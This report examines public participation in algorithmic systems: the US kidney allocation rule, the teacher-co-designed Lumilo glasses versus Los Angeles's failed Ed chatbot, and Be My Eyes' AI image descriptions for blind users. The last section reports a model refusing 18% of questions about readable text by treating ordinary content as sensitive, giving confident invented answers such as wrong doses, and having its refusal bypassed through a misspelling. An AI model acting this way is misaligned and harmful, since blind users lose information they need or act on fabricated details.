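The rule uses two scores. One ranks kidneys from 0 to 100 by ten facts about the donor, such as age and cause of death, with low scores for the best kidneys. The other ranks adult patients by how long they will probably live after a transplant, using age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier transplant. Analysts derived both by regression on the records of past patients and published the coefficients. For someone over 25 who is on dialysis, without diabetes or an earlier transplant, the raw patient score is:

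0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1)

A low score means a long expected life. The 20% of patients with the lowest scores get priority for kidneys that score 20 or less on a separate scale. All other kidneys are allocated using the ordinary categories and points.

Suppose Maria is 40 and has spent five years on dialysis. Her raw score is 0.71 + 0.56 = 1.27. On Friedewald's figures, a patient with that score was in the best 17%, so she qualifies. Frank is 58 and has spent seven years on dialysis. His score is 1.55 + 0.65 = 2.21, which is too high to qualify. Both live near the donor's hospital, have the same blood type and match the donor's tissue equally well.

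If a kidney with a score of 12 becomes available, Maria gets an offer before Frank, although he has waited longer. Both of them come after patients who are very hard to match, patients with a perfect tissue match who also qualify, former living donors and local children. If the next kidney has a score of 50, the order depends on points. Patients earn one point for each year of waiting, so Frank, with seven points, comes before Maria, with five.

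Diabetes would raise Maria's score to about 2.13, almost the same as Frank's, and she would lose her priority for the best kidneys. The formula does not include patients' race or income, but it does include diabetes, which is more common among people who have had poor care.

Age still matters a great deal. On the 2013 list, 97% of candidates aged 18 to 25 qualified, compared with 10% of those aged 46 to 55 and nobody over 55. But age was not the only factor, since a healthy 50-year-old who had not started dialysis would qualify. Friedewald told KFF Health News in *Kidney Sharing System May Change To Better Accomodate Older Patients*, "We certainly are not shutting off access to older people."

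The patient score is only moderately accurate. Given two recipients, it correctly predicts which will live longer about 69% of the time, and a model with every available factor reached only 71%. The committee therefore used the score to divide patients into two groups rather than rank them all. Two nearly identical patients on either side of the 20% line still get different priority.

### Public comments on the final proposal

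The network published the full proposal in September 2012 and took comments until December. Friedewald's report to the board shows how the committee handled the main comments.

| Comment | Response |
|---|---|
| Ask patients for special consent only for the riskiest kidneys | Adopted, for kidneys that score above 85 |
| Drop the fixed blood-test limit for type B patients who could take some type A kidneys | Adopted, with hospitals setting their own limits |
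| Among the hardest-to-match patients, put perfect tissue matches first | Adopted, at the request of the network's tissue-matching committee |
| Leave out, or cap, credit for dialysis before a patient joined the list | Rejected, because it would mainly harm patients from ethnic minorities |
| Reconsider the patient score because of its accuracy and its use of age | Kept unchanged |

Many of these comments came from professional committees and regional bodies, and the accepted ones were mostly technical. Patients had more influence earlier, while the network was still deciding what the formula was for.

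The credit for time on dialysis mattered more for racial fairness than any other part of the proposal. Under the old rules, a patient's waiting time began when a doctor put them on the list, which favoured people who saw specialists early. The new rules count waiting time from the start of dialysis, even if the patient joins the list years later. Three areas, including Los Angeles, had already tested this. Eight commenters opposed the change. The committee compared how long patients of different ethnicities had spent on dialysis before joining the list, kept the change and published its reason. The Australian government gave no such reason when it kept its deduction for unpaid care.

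### Results after 2014

The new rules took effect on 4 December 2014. *Early Changes in Kidney Distribution under the New Allocation System* (Massie et al., 2016) compared the first months with the period before. The transplant rate among candidates rose by 19% for Black patients, 13% for Hispanic patients and 47% for those aged 18 to 40. It fell by 7% for those aged 51 to 60 and by 10% for those over 60. Some of the early change was probably temporary, because patients newly credited with many years of dialysis reached the front of the queue together. Robinson also showed the panel a chart in which transplant rates for different races converged after 2014.

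The forecasts were therefore right about the direction of change for these groups. The proposal also included a forecast that the shipping of kidneys would increase only minimally, but the share sent outside the donor's local area rose from about 22% to 32%. More of the transplanted kidneys were also slow to start working.

It is less certain that recipients live longer, as the simulations predicted. The study *Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system* reports higher mortality after the change and suggests that middle-aged recipients may be affected more than others. The new rules gave priority to people who had spent years on dialysis, and these patients are often sicker. Lower average survival could therefore be a consequence of the fairer access the committee wanted.

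### The race adjustment

The revision left another racial disadvantage in place. Adults who have not started dialysis begin to collect waiting time when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. Laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and the common equations multiplied the result by about 1.16 or 1.21 if the patient was Black. A white patient with an estimate of 18 could join the list and begin collecting waiting time, while a Black patient with the same blood test, age and sex would have an estimate of about 21 and would have to wait until their kidneys got worse.

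Medical students and clinicians led much of the public campaign against the multiplier, and several hospitals stopped using it. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology, which included patients, recommended an equation without race. Patients also contributed to the change, and an audience member at Robinson's panel credited their feedback with the multiplier's removal.

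The network banned race-based estimates from its rules in July 2022. It gave hospitals a year, starting in January 2023, to find Black candidates whom the old equations had delayed and correct their waiting times. By mid-March 2024, hospitals had corrected the waiting times of more than 14,300 people, adding an average of about two years, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing. More than 2,800 of them had already received a transplant.

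In 2013 the committee had turned down a similar request from one region, to backdate waiting time to when a patient's kidney function first fell below 20. It replied that there was no reliable documentation. Ten years later hospitals had to search old records for this kind of evidence.

Race also affected the score for donated kidneys. The 2024 review *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* lists race among the inputs, and under the published coefficient, a kidney from a Black donor was scored as about 20% more likely to fail. The network removed race from the score in 2024.

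### People outside the debate

The revision changed how patients on the waiting list receive kidneys, so it did little for people whom no hospital had listed. In the Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, Robinson explains that regulators grade hospitals on their transplant outcomes, so a hospital may refuse a patient who has no car for check-ups or nobody at home to help during recovery. One surgeon told a meeting, "I can't afford to be a 95% surgeon in a 97% world." Dialysis credit helps such patients only if a hospital eventually accepts them.

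Nobody recruited participants systematically. Grawe heard about the Dallas meeting through a patient group, and another activist heard from his own kidney doctor, who was on the committee. Participants had to be well enough to travel and have time to attend. Younger patients stood to gain most from the life-years plan, but only 11% of adults on the 2013 waiting list were under 36, while 72% were over 45.

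The process took about 11 years from the first review to the new rules. If the official forecast was right, the final compromise would have saved about 8,400 more years of life annually than the old rules did. That would come to more than 12,000 over the 18 months between the board meeting and the launch. Some of the delay made the rules fairer, but some came from developing an age-matching plan before anyone had established that it was lawful.

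Robinson found that the committee's documents also hardly mentioned the local zones within which the network first offered most organs. Because of these zones, a patient's chances could be several times higher in one state than in another. The zones changed after Miriam Holman, a young woman who needed a lung transplant, went to court. The government began to act within days. The network then committed to removing the zones for other organs, and OPTN's *Eliminate the Use of DSA and Region in Kidney Allocation Policy* (2019) proposed this for kidneys, with new simulations and public comments. In 2021 a circle around the donor's hospital replaced the zones.

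More recent changes have come from the federal government. In July 2025 Medicare, the federal health insurer, began a six-year trial that adjusts payments to about 100 hospitals partly according to how many kidneys they transplant. This could make hospitals more willing to list risky patients. In November 2026 the American Association of Kidney Patients, which had taken part in the 2009 forum, welcomed steps by Congress in its statement *Kidney Patients Praise Congress for Transplant Reform Action* (2026).

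### What Robinson concludes

Robinson admires both the process and the resulting system, though he calls the outcome a messy compromise that gave nobody exactly what they wanted. He credits four practices: public participation, explanations that lay people can follow, forecasts of each option's effects, and audits by a body that does not run the system. He also found that people changed their minds about what was fair as they listened to each other at the meetings.

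He tests whether participation worked by comparing what the experts wanted before outsiders joined with what they got. By that test it did work, and he reports that many experts are still angry that the system does not maximise total benefit. In an email, an executive of the organisation that runs the network compared participation to putting a toddler's drawing on the wall. His test cannot separate the patients' influence from that of hospitals worried about their workload or lawyers worried about age discrimination.

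Robinson also acknowledges that the outreach was haphazard and that the archives contain little about the people who organised the meetings and helped participants understand one another. He warns that public debate about a formula can draw attention away from matters outside it, such as who gets onto the waiting list, and that a court can overturn within days a decision that took a committee years to reach.

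Kidney allocation also had advantages that few welfare or child protection agencies share: one national set of rules, decades of outcome data, a separate body of analysts, and doctors who often wanted the same thing as their patients. *Using Arts‐Based Methods to Involve People Living in Tower Hamlets* (Remfry, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites Robinson's case as one of the few examples of patients taking part in designing health algorithms.

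## Classroom AI designed with teachers

Lumilo is a pair of smart glasses that shows a teacher which pupils need help while the class works with AI tutoring software. To develop it, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh had maths teachers wear a prototype and walk around an empty classroom while its computers replayed recorded lessons. In Los Angeles, by contrast, the school district launched a chatbot called Ed in March 2024 and switched it off about three months later, and most of the comments on record from teachers and parents came after the shutdown.

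### How teachers shaped the glasses

An AI tutor gives a pupil problems, checks each step, offers hints and picks the next problem based on its estimate of what the pupil has mastered. Pupils are soon all working on different things, so the teacher easily loses track. Teachers told researchers that pupils often raise their hands when they don't need help, and that those who need it most are the least likely to ask.

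In *Co-Designing a Real-Time Classroom Orchestration Tool to Support Teacher–AI Complementarity*, Holstein, McLaren and Aleven (2019) describe how they began by asking five middle-school maths teachers (whose pupils are about 11 to 14) which superpowers they would like for their job, before any talk of data or screens. Each teacher wrote ideas on cards, ranked them, and could then add cards from earlier teachers. All five wanted to see pupils' thought processes, and to know who was truly stuck and who was almost there. "Knowing whether students really know something" ranked lower, although tutoring software's reports to teachers usually centre on estimates of mastery.

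In interviews, ten teachers worried that a dashboard would take their eyes off the class. Five of them then reacted to eleven sketched scenes from future classrooms. They rejected a system that would tell them to leave one pupil and move on to another, because they thought that decision was theirs. They liked a display in front of their eyes that showed who might need help without recommending what to do.

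The researchers next built prototypes with 16 teachers from nine schools. The first was a pair of plastic glasses frames and a picture of a classroom with labels over the pupils' heads. Later versions used real smart glasses, first with mock-up symbols and then with working software and the replayed lessons. Teachers talked through what they would do and which pupils they would help. When an alert appeared too often or too late, the researchers adjusted it, sometimes during the same session.

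| What teachers said | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| A separate screen would draw attention away from pupils | Put the display in glasses |
| A symbol alone does not explain what is wrong | Added a detail screen with the pupil's recent errors |
| Pupils change their behaviour when a teacher walks up | Let teachers view a pupil's screen from a distance |
| The alert for struggling pupils missed some and flagged others needlessly | Counted avoiding hints, and staying stuck after using them, as well as a high error rate |
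| They wanted to let a pupil try alone and then check back | Added a reminder that the teacher can attach to the pupil's symbol |
| They wanted "eyes in the back of my head" | Added a soft sound from the direction of a pupil who is misusing the software |

These changes are well documented. The researchers transcribed about 30 hours of prototyping sessions and sorted more than 1,100 quotations into themes. The same team wrote the record and built the tool, so it had some interest in showing that teachers mattered. The strongest evidence is therefore a case in which the team had assumed that teachers would rather walk over and look at a pupil's screen than view it through the glasses, and the teachers persuaded it otherwise.

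Some preferences changed once teachers had a prototype to try. Four of the first five teachers wanted to know which pupils were making careless errors, but all three teachers in the first prototype sessions were uneasy about a computer judging a pupil's motivation. Teachers also came to want suggestions about which pupils to help, although they had rejected a similar idea when it was a sketch. A single survey at the start would have missed both changes.

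The teachers had less influence over the tutoring software itself. In the interviews they had asked to customise it and to override it, for example by freezing every screen during an explanation. The researchers decided to build a tool that would help teachers notice what was happening and decide what to do, but would not let them control the tutor. Using Lumilo in lessons made the tutor's limitations easier to see but gave teachers no way to correct them, and they raised the matter again. One wanted to tell a pupil why the tutor had set them twenty problems when a classmate had only two. Another kept giving the same explanation to one pupil after another and wished the tutor could learn it.

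The work on the glasses can still fairly be called co-design, because teachers took part in repeated rounds and their objections changed the result. But all of these teachers had already used adaptive learning software in class, so the process could not show whether other teachers wanted such software at all.

### The classroom experiment

Teachers can be wrong about which pupils need help, so the researchers also measured what teachers did in class. In an earlier study of seven classes, four teachers said they tried to spend most of their time on pupils they expected to struggle. But measurements of where teachers stood showed no significant link between a pupil's test scores and the time the teacher spent with them. The team therefore ran four pilot studies, with 14 teachers and 304 pupils, and refined Lumilo based on where teachers actually went.

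The experiment that followed involved 343 pupils in 18 classes, with eight teachers in four schools, according to Holstein and Aleven (2021), in *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education*. Each teacher had taught middle-school maths for at least five years and had used AI tutors before. The researchers randomly assigned classes to three conditions, spreading each teacher's classes across them:

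- In the ordinary condition, the teacher walked around and looked over pupils' shoulders.
- In the reduced condition, the teacher wore glasses that could show any pupil's screen from a distance but gave no alerts or analysis.
- In the full condition, the teacher wore the complete version of Lumilo.

Pupils sat a 15-minute test on solving linear equations, worked for two lessons with an AI tutor called Lynnette, and sat another 15-minute test. The researchers excluded 57 pupils who missed a day and analysed the other 286.

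Pupils learned more with the full version than in either of the other conditions. But according to The Hechinger Report's *The psychological impact of student surveillance on learning*, more than half of the gain over an ordinary class came from the glasses alone, since it also appeared with the reduced version. Pupils worked harder and tried fewer tricks when they saw the glasses, whether or not the teacher was using them. Holstein expects this effect to fade as the novelty wears off, and warns schools against using the study to justify watching pupils more closely.

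The analysis itself changed whom teachers helped. In the two conditions without it, pupils who started with more knowledge tended to gain more from the tutor, as often happens with such software. In the full condition, teachers spent much more of their time with pupils who had scored low on the first test. Those pupils improved more than similar pupils in the other classes, while the strongest pupils did about as well as they would have otherwise, so the gap narrowed. During the pilots, a teacher's visit to a pupil had lasted about 24 seconds on average, so brief attention may be enough to help if it goes to the right pupils.

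Random assignment makes this good evidence that the alerts helped these classes, but the study covered one topic over two lessons, with a test soon afterwards. One in six pupils dropped out of the analysis. The 2026 paper *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* cites the result in support of directing tutors towards struggling pupils, but adds that evidence on how to do so in real classrooms is still limited. Holstein planned a larger national study for 2020 but postponed it when the pandemic closed schools.

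### Why the result does not show that co-design works

The experiment compared a tool designed with teachers, a cut-down version of that tool, and no tool. It did not test co-design, because no group used a tool designed without teachers. Even the cut-down glasses let teachers view screens from afar, a feature the teachers had asked for.

A test of co-design would compare Lumilo with glasses that engineers had built for the same classrooms, with the same hardware and data, but without consulting teachers. Those glasses might well have shown an estimate of mastery over each pupil's head, since tutoring systems already calculate it. If pupils learned as much with them, the teachers' contribution would have made no measurable difference to learning, though it might still have made the tool more pleasant to use. If pupils learned less, co-design might explain some of the difference, but so might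 the pilots, because the team also used measurements of teachers' behaviour to refine Lumilo.

Researchers have practical reasons to skip this comparison, which would mean paying for a second tool they expect to be worse. The successor project does not include it either. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024) describes a grant of almost $2 million, running to June 2027, for Lumilo 2. This time pupils as well as teachers will take part in the co-design sessions. About 60 classes will join the pilots and two experiments. One experiment will compare live information with information that stops at the current day. The other will test whether recommendations about whom to help, and how, add anything to the alerts. This should show whether teachers were right to change their minds about the recommendations.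 In both experiments, the control group will use a reduced version of Lumilo 2.

Co-design has also spread to other classroom tools. In *Extending the Textbook*, Beniwal, Prajapati and colleagues (2025) used it for AI interfaces that extend printed textbooks in Indian classrooms.

### The Los Angeles chatbot

The chatbot Ed began as a plan by Alberto Carvalho, who ran the Los Angeles Unified School District. He announced it in his annual speech in August 2023 as part of an "Individual Acceleration Plan" for every pupil. According to Education Week's *AI Chatbot ‘Ed’ Will Be L.A. Unified’s Newest Student Adviser, Superintendent Says* (2023), Carvalho modelled the acceleration plans on the individual education plans that American schools must write for disabled pupils. Disability advocates had criticised the district for not properly managing its existing education plans.

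The district wanted a product that did not exist, so it invited companies to build it. LAist's *Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD’s AI chatbot, fails* reports that the district considered three companies and chose AllHere, a Boston start-up. The district calls the process rigorous and competitive. It does not appear to have said that any parent, teacher or pupil helped to write the requirements or choose the company, though some may have done so out of public view. About 1,000 pupils used a pilot version from January 2024, Education Week (2024) reported, and the district opened Ed to 55,000 in March. The pilot, which lasted less than three months, could reveal faults in the chatbot, but the district had already decided what to buy.

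Ed, the Los Angeles Unified School District's student chatbot, appeared as a smiling sun. It could tell pupils what the cafeteria was serving, wake them up and direct them to mental health services, and it was meant to nudge those who were falling behind. Chapman (2024) reported in *Future of LAUSD’s AI student chatbot in doubt 3 months after launch* that in June the district's contractor, AllHere, furloughed most of its staff and its founder left. The district had promised that people would supervise the chatbot, and nobody could do so without AllHere's staff, so the district switched it off. It had paid about $3 million of a contract worth up to $6 million.

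The company's collapse was the immediate cause of the failure. In July 2024 Carvalho said the district still did not know why the company had collapsed. Consulting parents would probably not have prevented it, since they could hardly have noticed money troubles that the district says it missed.

Ed seems to have been struggling even apart from the collapse. *Carvalho, who unplugged school AI chatbot, wants task force* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports that it was hard to find pupils, teachers or other staff who had used any part of the system since its launch. A district spokesperson would not tell reporters how many people had used the chatbot. Dan Chang, a maths teacher and parent who was running for the school board, told LA School Report that it had never been very useful. Carvalho maintained that the product worked and that everyone he had spoken to agreed.

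Privacy was a second weakness. Chris Whiteley, a former senior director at AllHere, said the chatbot pulled in all the information the district held on a pupil and the pupil's family every time the pupil sent a message, even just "Hello". Whiteley also said the company had processed data on overseas servers, in violation of its contract, but knew of no leak. Carvalho said AllHere denied the allegations. Parents might have objected to this design if someone had explained it to them beforehand.

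Once the chatbot was gone, people objected, and several questioned the whole purchase. "All we want are smaller class sizes and happy teachers," said Joanna Belson, the parent of a final-year pupil. Another parent could not reconcile the chatbot with the district's new ban on mobile phones. The teachers' union asked for an outside investigation and said that any future AI tools must be part of collective bargaining. Bargaining would give teachers a stronger position than attending meetings, because an agreement would bind the district, but parents and pupils have no equivalent.

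Carvalho promised a task force of independent experts to review the affair, with the aim of resuming the project. He resigned in June 2026 during an FBI investigation over the chatbot venture, MyNewsLA's *Alberto Carvalho Resigns as LAUSD Superintendent Amidst Investigation* (2026) reported. He denied wrongdoing and at that point faced no charges, according to KLVI's *Carvalho Resigns As L.A. Schools Superintendent* (2026).

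San Diego's school district, like Los Angeles's, left people out. The Markup's *California's two biggest school districts botched AI deals* (2024) reported that two members of San Diego's elected school board said they had not known the district had signed a contract for a tool that suggests grades for pupils' writing. They therefore could not have consulted parents before it was signed. They learned of the contract after a teacher told journalists that the tool saved time and reduced burnout but sometimes gave the wrong grade.

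After Ed's failure, an official from a Texas school district told Education Week (2024) that schools should decide what they want a tool to do before looking for a seller. The Lumilo team had done this by asking teachers about superpowers. But co-design doesn't explain the whole difference between the two projects, because Lumilo was a grant-funded study with a few hundred pupils and no deadline for a district-wide launch. Lumilo has also had trouble reaching ordinary schools. A teacher quoted in The Hechinger Report's *These glasses give teachers superpowers* found the glasses too heavy to wear for long.

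### Where pupils and teachers disagreed

Pupils had little part in designing the first Lumilo. They commented at the end of pilot lessons, after the researchers had settled most of its features. Their reactions were mostly warm. One who had feared that the teacher would "spy on us" later said it was awesome that the teacher "just knew when I needed help". But the teacher who had just worn the glasses asked for these comments in class, so some pupils may have kept their doubts to themselves.

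Pupils were franker in a separate study, *Designing for Complementarity*, in which Holstein, McLaren and Aleven met 10 teachers and 14 pupils one at a time. All had used some form of adaptive software in class. They rated each sketch of a possible feature as positive, neutral or negative, then read what the other group had thought of it and could propose an alternative. The set grew from 11 sketches to 24.

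| Proposed feature | Teachers | Pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Alert the teacher when a pupil is frustrated or misbehaving | Among their favourites | Liked alerts about needing help, but found those about emotions "really creepy" |
| Ask the pupil before sharing certain information, such as emotions | Generally agreed about emotions | Their favourite |
| Advise a stuck pupil to ask for help, and alert the teacher only if that fails | Some wanted to know at once | Among their favourites |
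| Remind the teacher of pupils they have not visited recently | Mostly positive, though a few felt judged | Among their favourites |
| Let pupils hide all their data from the teacher | Their least favourite | Third from the bottom |
| Let parents watch their child's activity during lessons | Mostly opposed | Opposed |

Teachers had helped to design Lumilo's misbehaviour alerts, yet one pupil described such alerts as "basically the AI ratting out the child". Frontline staff can therefore have a real say in a tool's design and still produce something that the people it monitors resent. The dispute was partly solvable, because most pupils rejected a general right to hide their data. They wanted to be asked about their feelings, and they accepted that a teacher should know when someone was badly stuck. For stuck pupils, some teachers and some pupils arrived at the same compromise, in which the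 software would tell the teacher at once if a pupil had not followed its advice to ask for help.

Each group also disliked being watched. Teachers enjoyed seeing pupils' data, but one said of the reminder about neglected pupils, "It's just too much in my business now." Teachers feared that administrators would judge them on classroom data taken out of context, and pupils feared the same from parents and future employers.

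No parents took part, though one of the 24 ideas was live monitoring for parents. A teacher had proposed it so that parents of a misbehaving child could see that the teacher was trying. Pupils and teachers, the people parents would have been watching, rejected it. Some parents might have welcomed it, while others might have found it as intrusive as the pupils did. Fourteen pupils and ten teachers from two cities are too few to show how common any of these opinions are.

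### When adults may speak for a child

Teachers are the best judges of whether information is usable in a lesson. They can also interpret an alert in ways the software cannot. Lumilo once reported that a normally diligent pupil had been idle for more than five minutes. The teacher asked how the pupil was feeling, learned of a break-up the weekend before, and excused the pupil from maths that day. But teachers also have an interest in keeping a class quiet and orderly and in not looking negligent, so their approval of an alert is weak evidence that it is good for the pupil.

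Parents have the stronger claim on matters beyond the lesson, such as which company holds a child's data and for how long, and how much of the school day the child spends on a screen. They also have reason to comment on district spending, as the Los Angeles parents did. Parents know less about what happens in the classroom. A parent worried about a child's progress may want live monitoring without realising that the child would stop asking questions if someone at home were watching.

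Children of 11 to 14 can speak for themselves about embarrassment, trust and what would make them ask for help, and adults could not reliably answer for them. Teachers thought they knew which pupils would not work well together, for example, but their pupils disagreed. Still, a pupil's preference need not always prevail. A pupil who has been stuck for twenty minutes may want to be left alone, but a teacher can fairly object that working alone "hasn't been working". Younger children, and those who cannot easily communicate, will depend more on adults, but designers can still watch how these children react to a prototype.

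Classroom AI can fail disabled pupils when nobody consults them. In one Lumilo lesson, an alert flagged a pupil for possibly abusing the tutor's hints. The teacher thought this was out of character, went over, and found that the pupil was colour-blind. The tutor marked right answers in green and wrong ones in red, and the pupil, unable to tell them apart, was relying on hints instead. The teacher's judgement spared the pupil an accusation of cheating, but a colour-blind pupil who had tried the tutor during its development could have pointed out the fault before it reached a classroom.

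Lumilo itself could have similar faults. It showed a "Zzz" over any pupil who had done nothing for two minutes. A girl with a muscle condition might need three minutes to enter one line of an equation, so she would appear idle each time. She, her parents or a teacher who knew her could explain this to the designers, but a substitute teacher would see only the symbol. During the replayed lessons, teachers had asked to adjust the alert limits themselves, but the researchers left that for future work.

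## AI image description for blind people

The phone app Be My Eyes has connected blind and low-vision people with sighted volunteers since 2015. In September 2023 the company began to roll out Be My AI, a feature that describes photographs using a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Be My Eyes had thousands of blind people try the feature before its general release. Testers reported errors and fought to have the app describe people's faces.

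### How the app describes a photograph

The user takes a photo or shares one from the phone's library, and the app sends it to the model. A few seconds later the phone reads out a description, and the user can ask follow-up questions. Commercial apps keep their instructions to the model private, but *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) includes those of VisionPal, a research app modelled on the commercial ones. VisionPal asks the model for one sentence that would be useful to a blind person, without stating the obvious. It resends the photo and the whole conversation with each follow-up question.

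According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety report on the model behind Be My AI, the company first trained the model to predict the next word in documents, then adjusted it towards answers that human trainers preferred. The model therefore writes a likely description of a label instead of copying its text. If glare hides part of a dose, the model may write a fluent sentence that gives 200 mg when the printed dose is 100 mg.

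Errors made by a screen reader, the older software that reads on-screen text aloud, are easier to catch than errors in AI image descriptions. SmarterArticles (2026) points out in *When Help Makes Things Up* that a user who hears a garbled word can go through it letter by letter. A blind user has no such text to go back to when an AI describes a photograph.

Blind people do catch absurd errors. Respondents to a survey in Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), *It's trained by non-disabled people*, had heard boots described as food and green beans as spark plugs. Another respondent's app mistook canned pears for canned peaches, to which her husband was severely allergic. The two cans would feel much the same. In an earlier experiment that Garg and colleagues cite, blind participants noticed only about half of an object recogniser's mistakes, even after repeated attempts.

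### The 2023 trial

Be My Eyes began testing the assistant with a small group of employees in early February 2023, according to OpenAI's *Be My Eyes*. From March to early August, nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested it. By September the group had grown to 16,000 people, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day, or about 1.6 each. Be My Eyes' *Announcing ‘Be My AI’* (2023), published on 25 September, says over 19,000 testers contributed to the feature's "design and function".

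OpenAI summarised what the testers reported and what the two companies did. Some of the companies' changes are more closely linked to the testers' reports than others.

| What testers reported | What followed | Evidence that testers caused it |
|---|---|---|
| The model made basic errors with great confidence, such as listing a menu item that did not exist | OpenAI reduced the errors, and testers noticed better reading of text and fuller descriptions | Moderate: OpenAI gives no figures, and over 1,000 other early users and outside experts were also reporting faults |
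| Errors remained | Be My Eyes warned users not to rely on the tool for prescriptions, allergens or crossing the street, or to give up a white cane or guide dog | Moderate: OpenAI ties the warnings to the remaining risks, not to a tester's request |
| The model sometimes failed to identify or process an image | Users could switch to a human volunteer | Weak: the company had planned this before the trial grew |
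| They wanted to know what people looked like | The app described faces again, without names | Strong: both companies cite the testers' requests |

AppleVis, a website for blind users of Apple products, mentioned the volunteer option in *Be My Eyes Unveils New Virtual Volunteer With Advanced Visual Recognition Capabilities* (March 2023). The option was a sensible safeguard, but the testers can't have prompted it.

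### The dispute over faces

At first the app described people in photographs, but by July 2023 it had stopped doing so for Jonathan Mosen, an early tester and the blind chief executive of an employment agency. He thought he should have the same information as a sighted person. Other testers wanted to check their own appearance, follow social media and enjoy family photographs. One told OpenAI how much it had meant to get descriptions of relatives, including some who had died.

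In *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*, a New York Times article reprinted by Deccan Herald, OpenAI policy researcher Sandhini Agarwal explained the company's reasons for hiding faces. The model could recognise some people, mainly public figures, and OpenAI did not want to release a facial recognition tool. The model might also misidentify people or make unwelcome judgements about their gender or emotions.

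The law was another obstacle, because Illinois and European countries require consent for the use of biometric data such as a faceprint, a set of measurements that identifies a face. Illinois requires written permission, which goes further than most American states, according to Michigan Public (2025). In July 2025 Google settled an Illinois lawsuit for $9 million. The suit alleged that one of its educational tools had collected pupils' voice and facial data without written permission.

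In mid-September 2023 the app went from blurring faces to rejecting every image that contained one. David Redmond, who is blind and writes for the charity Vision Ireland, recalled that arguments in Facebook groups became very heated and that many people blamed Be My Eyes. On 18 September the company sided with the testers in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023). It said it was asking for descriptions of faces, not identification, and warned that it might not be able to fully restore face descriptions in the short term.

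The next morning Be My Eyes updated its privacy policy, and soon afterwards the app was describing faces again. When Redmond asked the chief executive what had happened, he only confirmed that the feature was working. The company's founder told Vision Ireland's podcast that Be My Eyes had got round the problem by blocking the feature in Illinois while it tried to have the state's law changed, as Joe Lonergan reported. The companies urgently wanted a solution because of the testers' protests, and the block let them restore the feature, though not for blind people in Illinois.

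A week later OpenAI published its policy. The model would refuse to identify people, to state sensitive traits such as age or race, or to guess at things a picture cannot show, such as personality. In internal tests it refused more than 98% of requests to identify someone. OpenAI was designing an exception for Be My Eyes that would allow descriptions of faces and people but not names. The company left open whether blind people should get special treatment on such questions more generally, and hoped one day to let them identify people as sighted people do.

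The testers' argument from equality supports descriptions better than names. If a blind man photographs the guests at his table at a wedding, a description tells him only what any sighted guest can see, such as that the woman opposite has grey hair and is laughing. A sighted stranger could not learn her name from her face, and an app that supplied it would let anybody with a phone identify her. But if she is his aunt, a sighted nephew would recognise her, so the ban on names leaves him at a disadvantage. An app could solve this by recognising only people who had agreed to let him store their faces, though it would then hold the kind of biometric data that the Illinois law covers.

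Description and identification are also hard to separate in practice, because one model does both. Redmond once received a person's name without asking for it. He compared the dispute to the rule that taxi drivers must accept guide dogs even if they object to animals in the car, and thought society had not yet decided whether blind people's access should also override the objections of the people photographed.

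AI systems still describe people to blind users. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* reports that Milagros Costabel, a blind journalist, uses Be My Eyes to assess her appearance. It also raises concerns about the psychological effect of opinions from models trained on conventional beauty standards, which is similar to one of OpenAI's original concerns.

Apps without a special arrangement may be less predictable. VisionPal used an OpenAI model with no added rules about people. It repeatedly refused to describe gender or eye colour to one participant, but it described two others' own appearance to them. Another participant accidentally got past the refusal by misspelling his question.

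### Errors since the trial

The VisionPal study gives the best measure of how often AI image description tools are wrong in daily life. For two weeks in late 2024, 20 blind or low-vision people used VisionPal, an app running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and kept a diary of each use. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues then checked 551 photographs and the conversations about them. About 92% of the first descriptions contained no invented detail. In an earlier diary study by the same team, which used a somewhat different scale, only 32% of an older model's descriptions matched what a person would have said.

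The answers to follow-up questions were much worse. Participants asked 549 questions answerable from the photographs, and 22% of the replies contained something false. For questions about text, the error rate was 35%, and the errors included wrong cooking times and medicine doses. The model also refused 18% of the questions about text, mostly because it treated the content as sensitive, and so withheld some letters that people needed to read. When text was unreadable, it tended to give a confident answer anyway.

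Participants rated the trustworthiness of the app's information at 3.8 out of 5 on average. Low ratings usually followed errors that they could check at once. One man asked whether there was mould on his cheese, and the app told him there was none, but a friend with him could see it. Ratings from people who had nobody with them to check the answers are weak evidence of accuracy.

Part of the problem is that blind users cannot see whether their photographs are blurred. Garg and colleagues tested four models on 1,859 pictures of household products that blind people had taken. The best result was 98% correct on clear pictures but only 75% on blurred, tilted or badly framed ones, although people could still recognise the products. Models released since then may do better.

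Garg and colleagues also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision users in March 2025, and their answers suggest that warnings have a limited effect. About 45% said they would mostly or almost always use AI alone to read a medication label, a use Be My Eyes warns against. More than half rarely or never checked a product description with a sighted person. One reason was that many found it embarrassing to discuss personal matters with a stranger. A warning to ask somebody else does not help much when people use the tool partly to avoid doing that.

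### The American Foundation for the Blind's survey

The largest recent survey comes from the American Foundation for the Blind, a US non-profit. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports responses collected between July and October 2025 from 1,735 adults who used AI, 1,070 of them disabled. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026) is a follow-up analysis of the 622 who used AI to describe images, 290 of whom were blind or had low vision.

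Among the blind and low-vision users, 21% said a mistake in a description had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users. One had asked about a tube of ointment and was told the directions were to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". Another would have made serious mistakes on a tax return without a human check. The survey counts only errors that users noticed, so it probably undercounts the harm.

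About half of the blind and low-vision users relied on descriptions every day, compared with 9% of the sighted users, so they had many more chances to encounter an error. The gap between the groups therefore does not show that the tools are less accurate for blind people. Hanuschock and Silverman also point out that blind and low-vision users use descriptions for riskier tasks and cannot look at the image to check.

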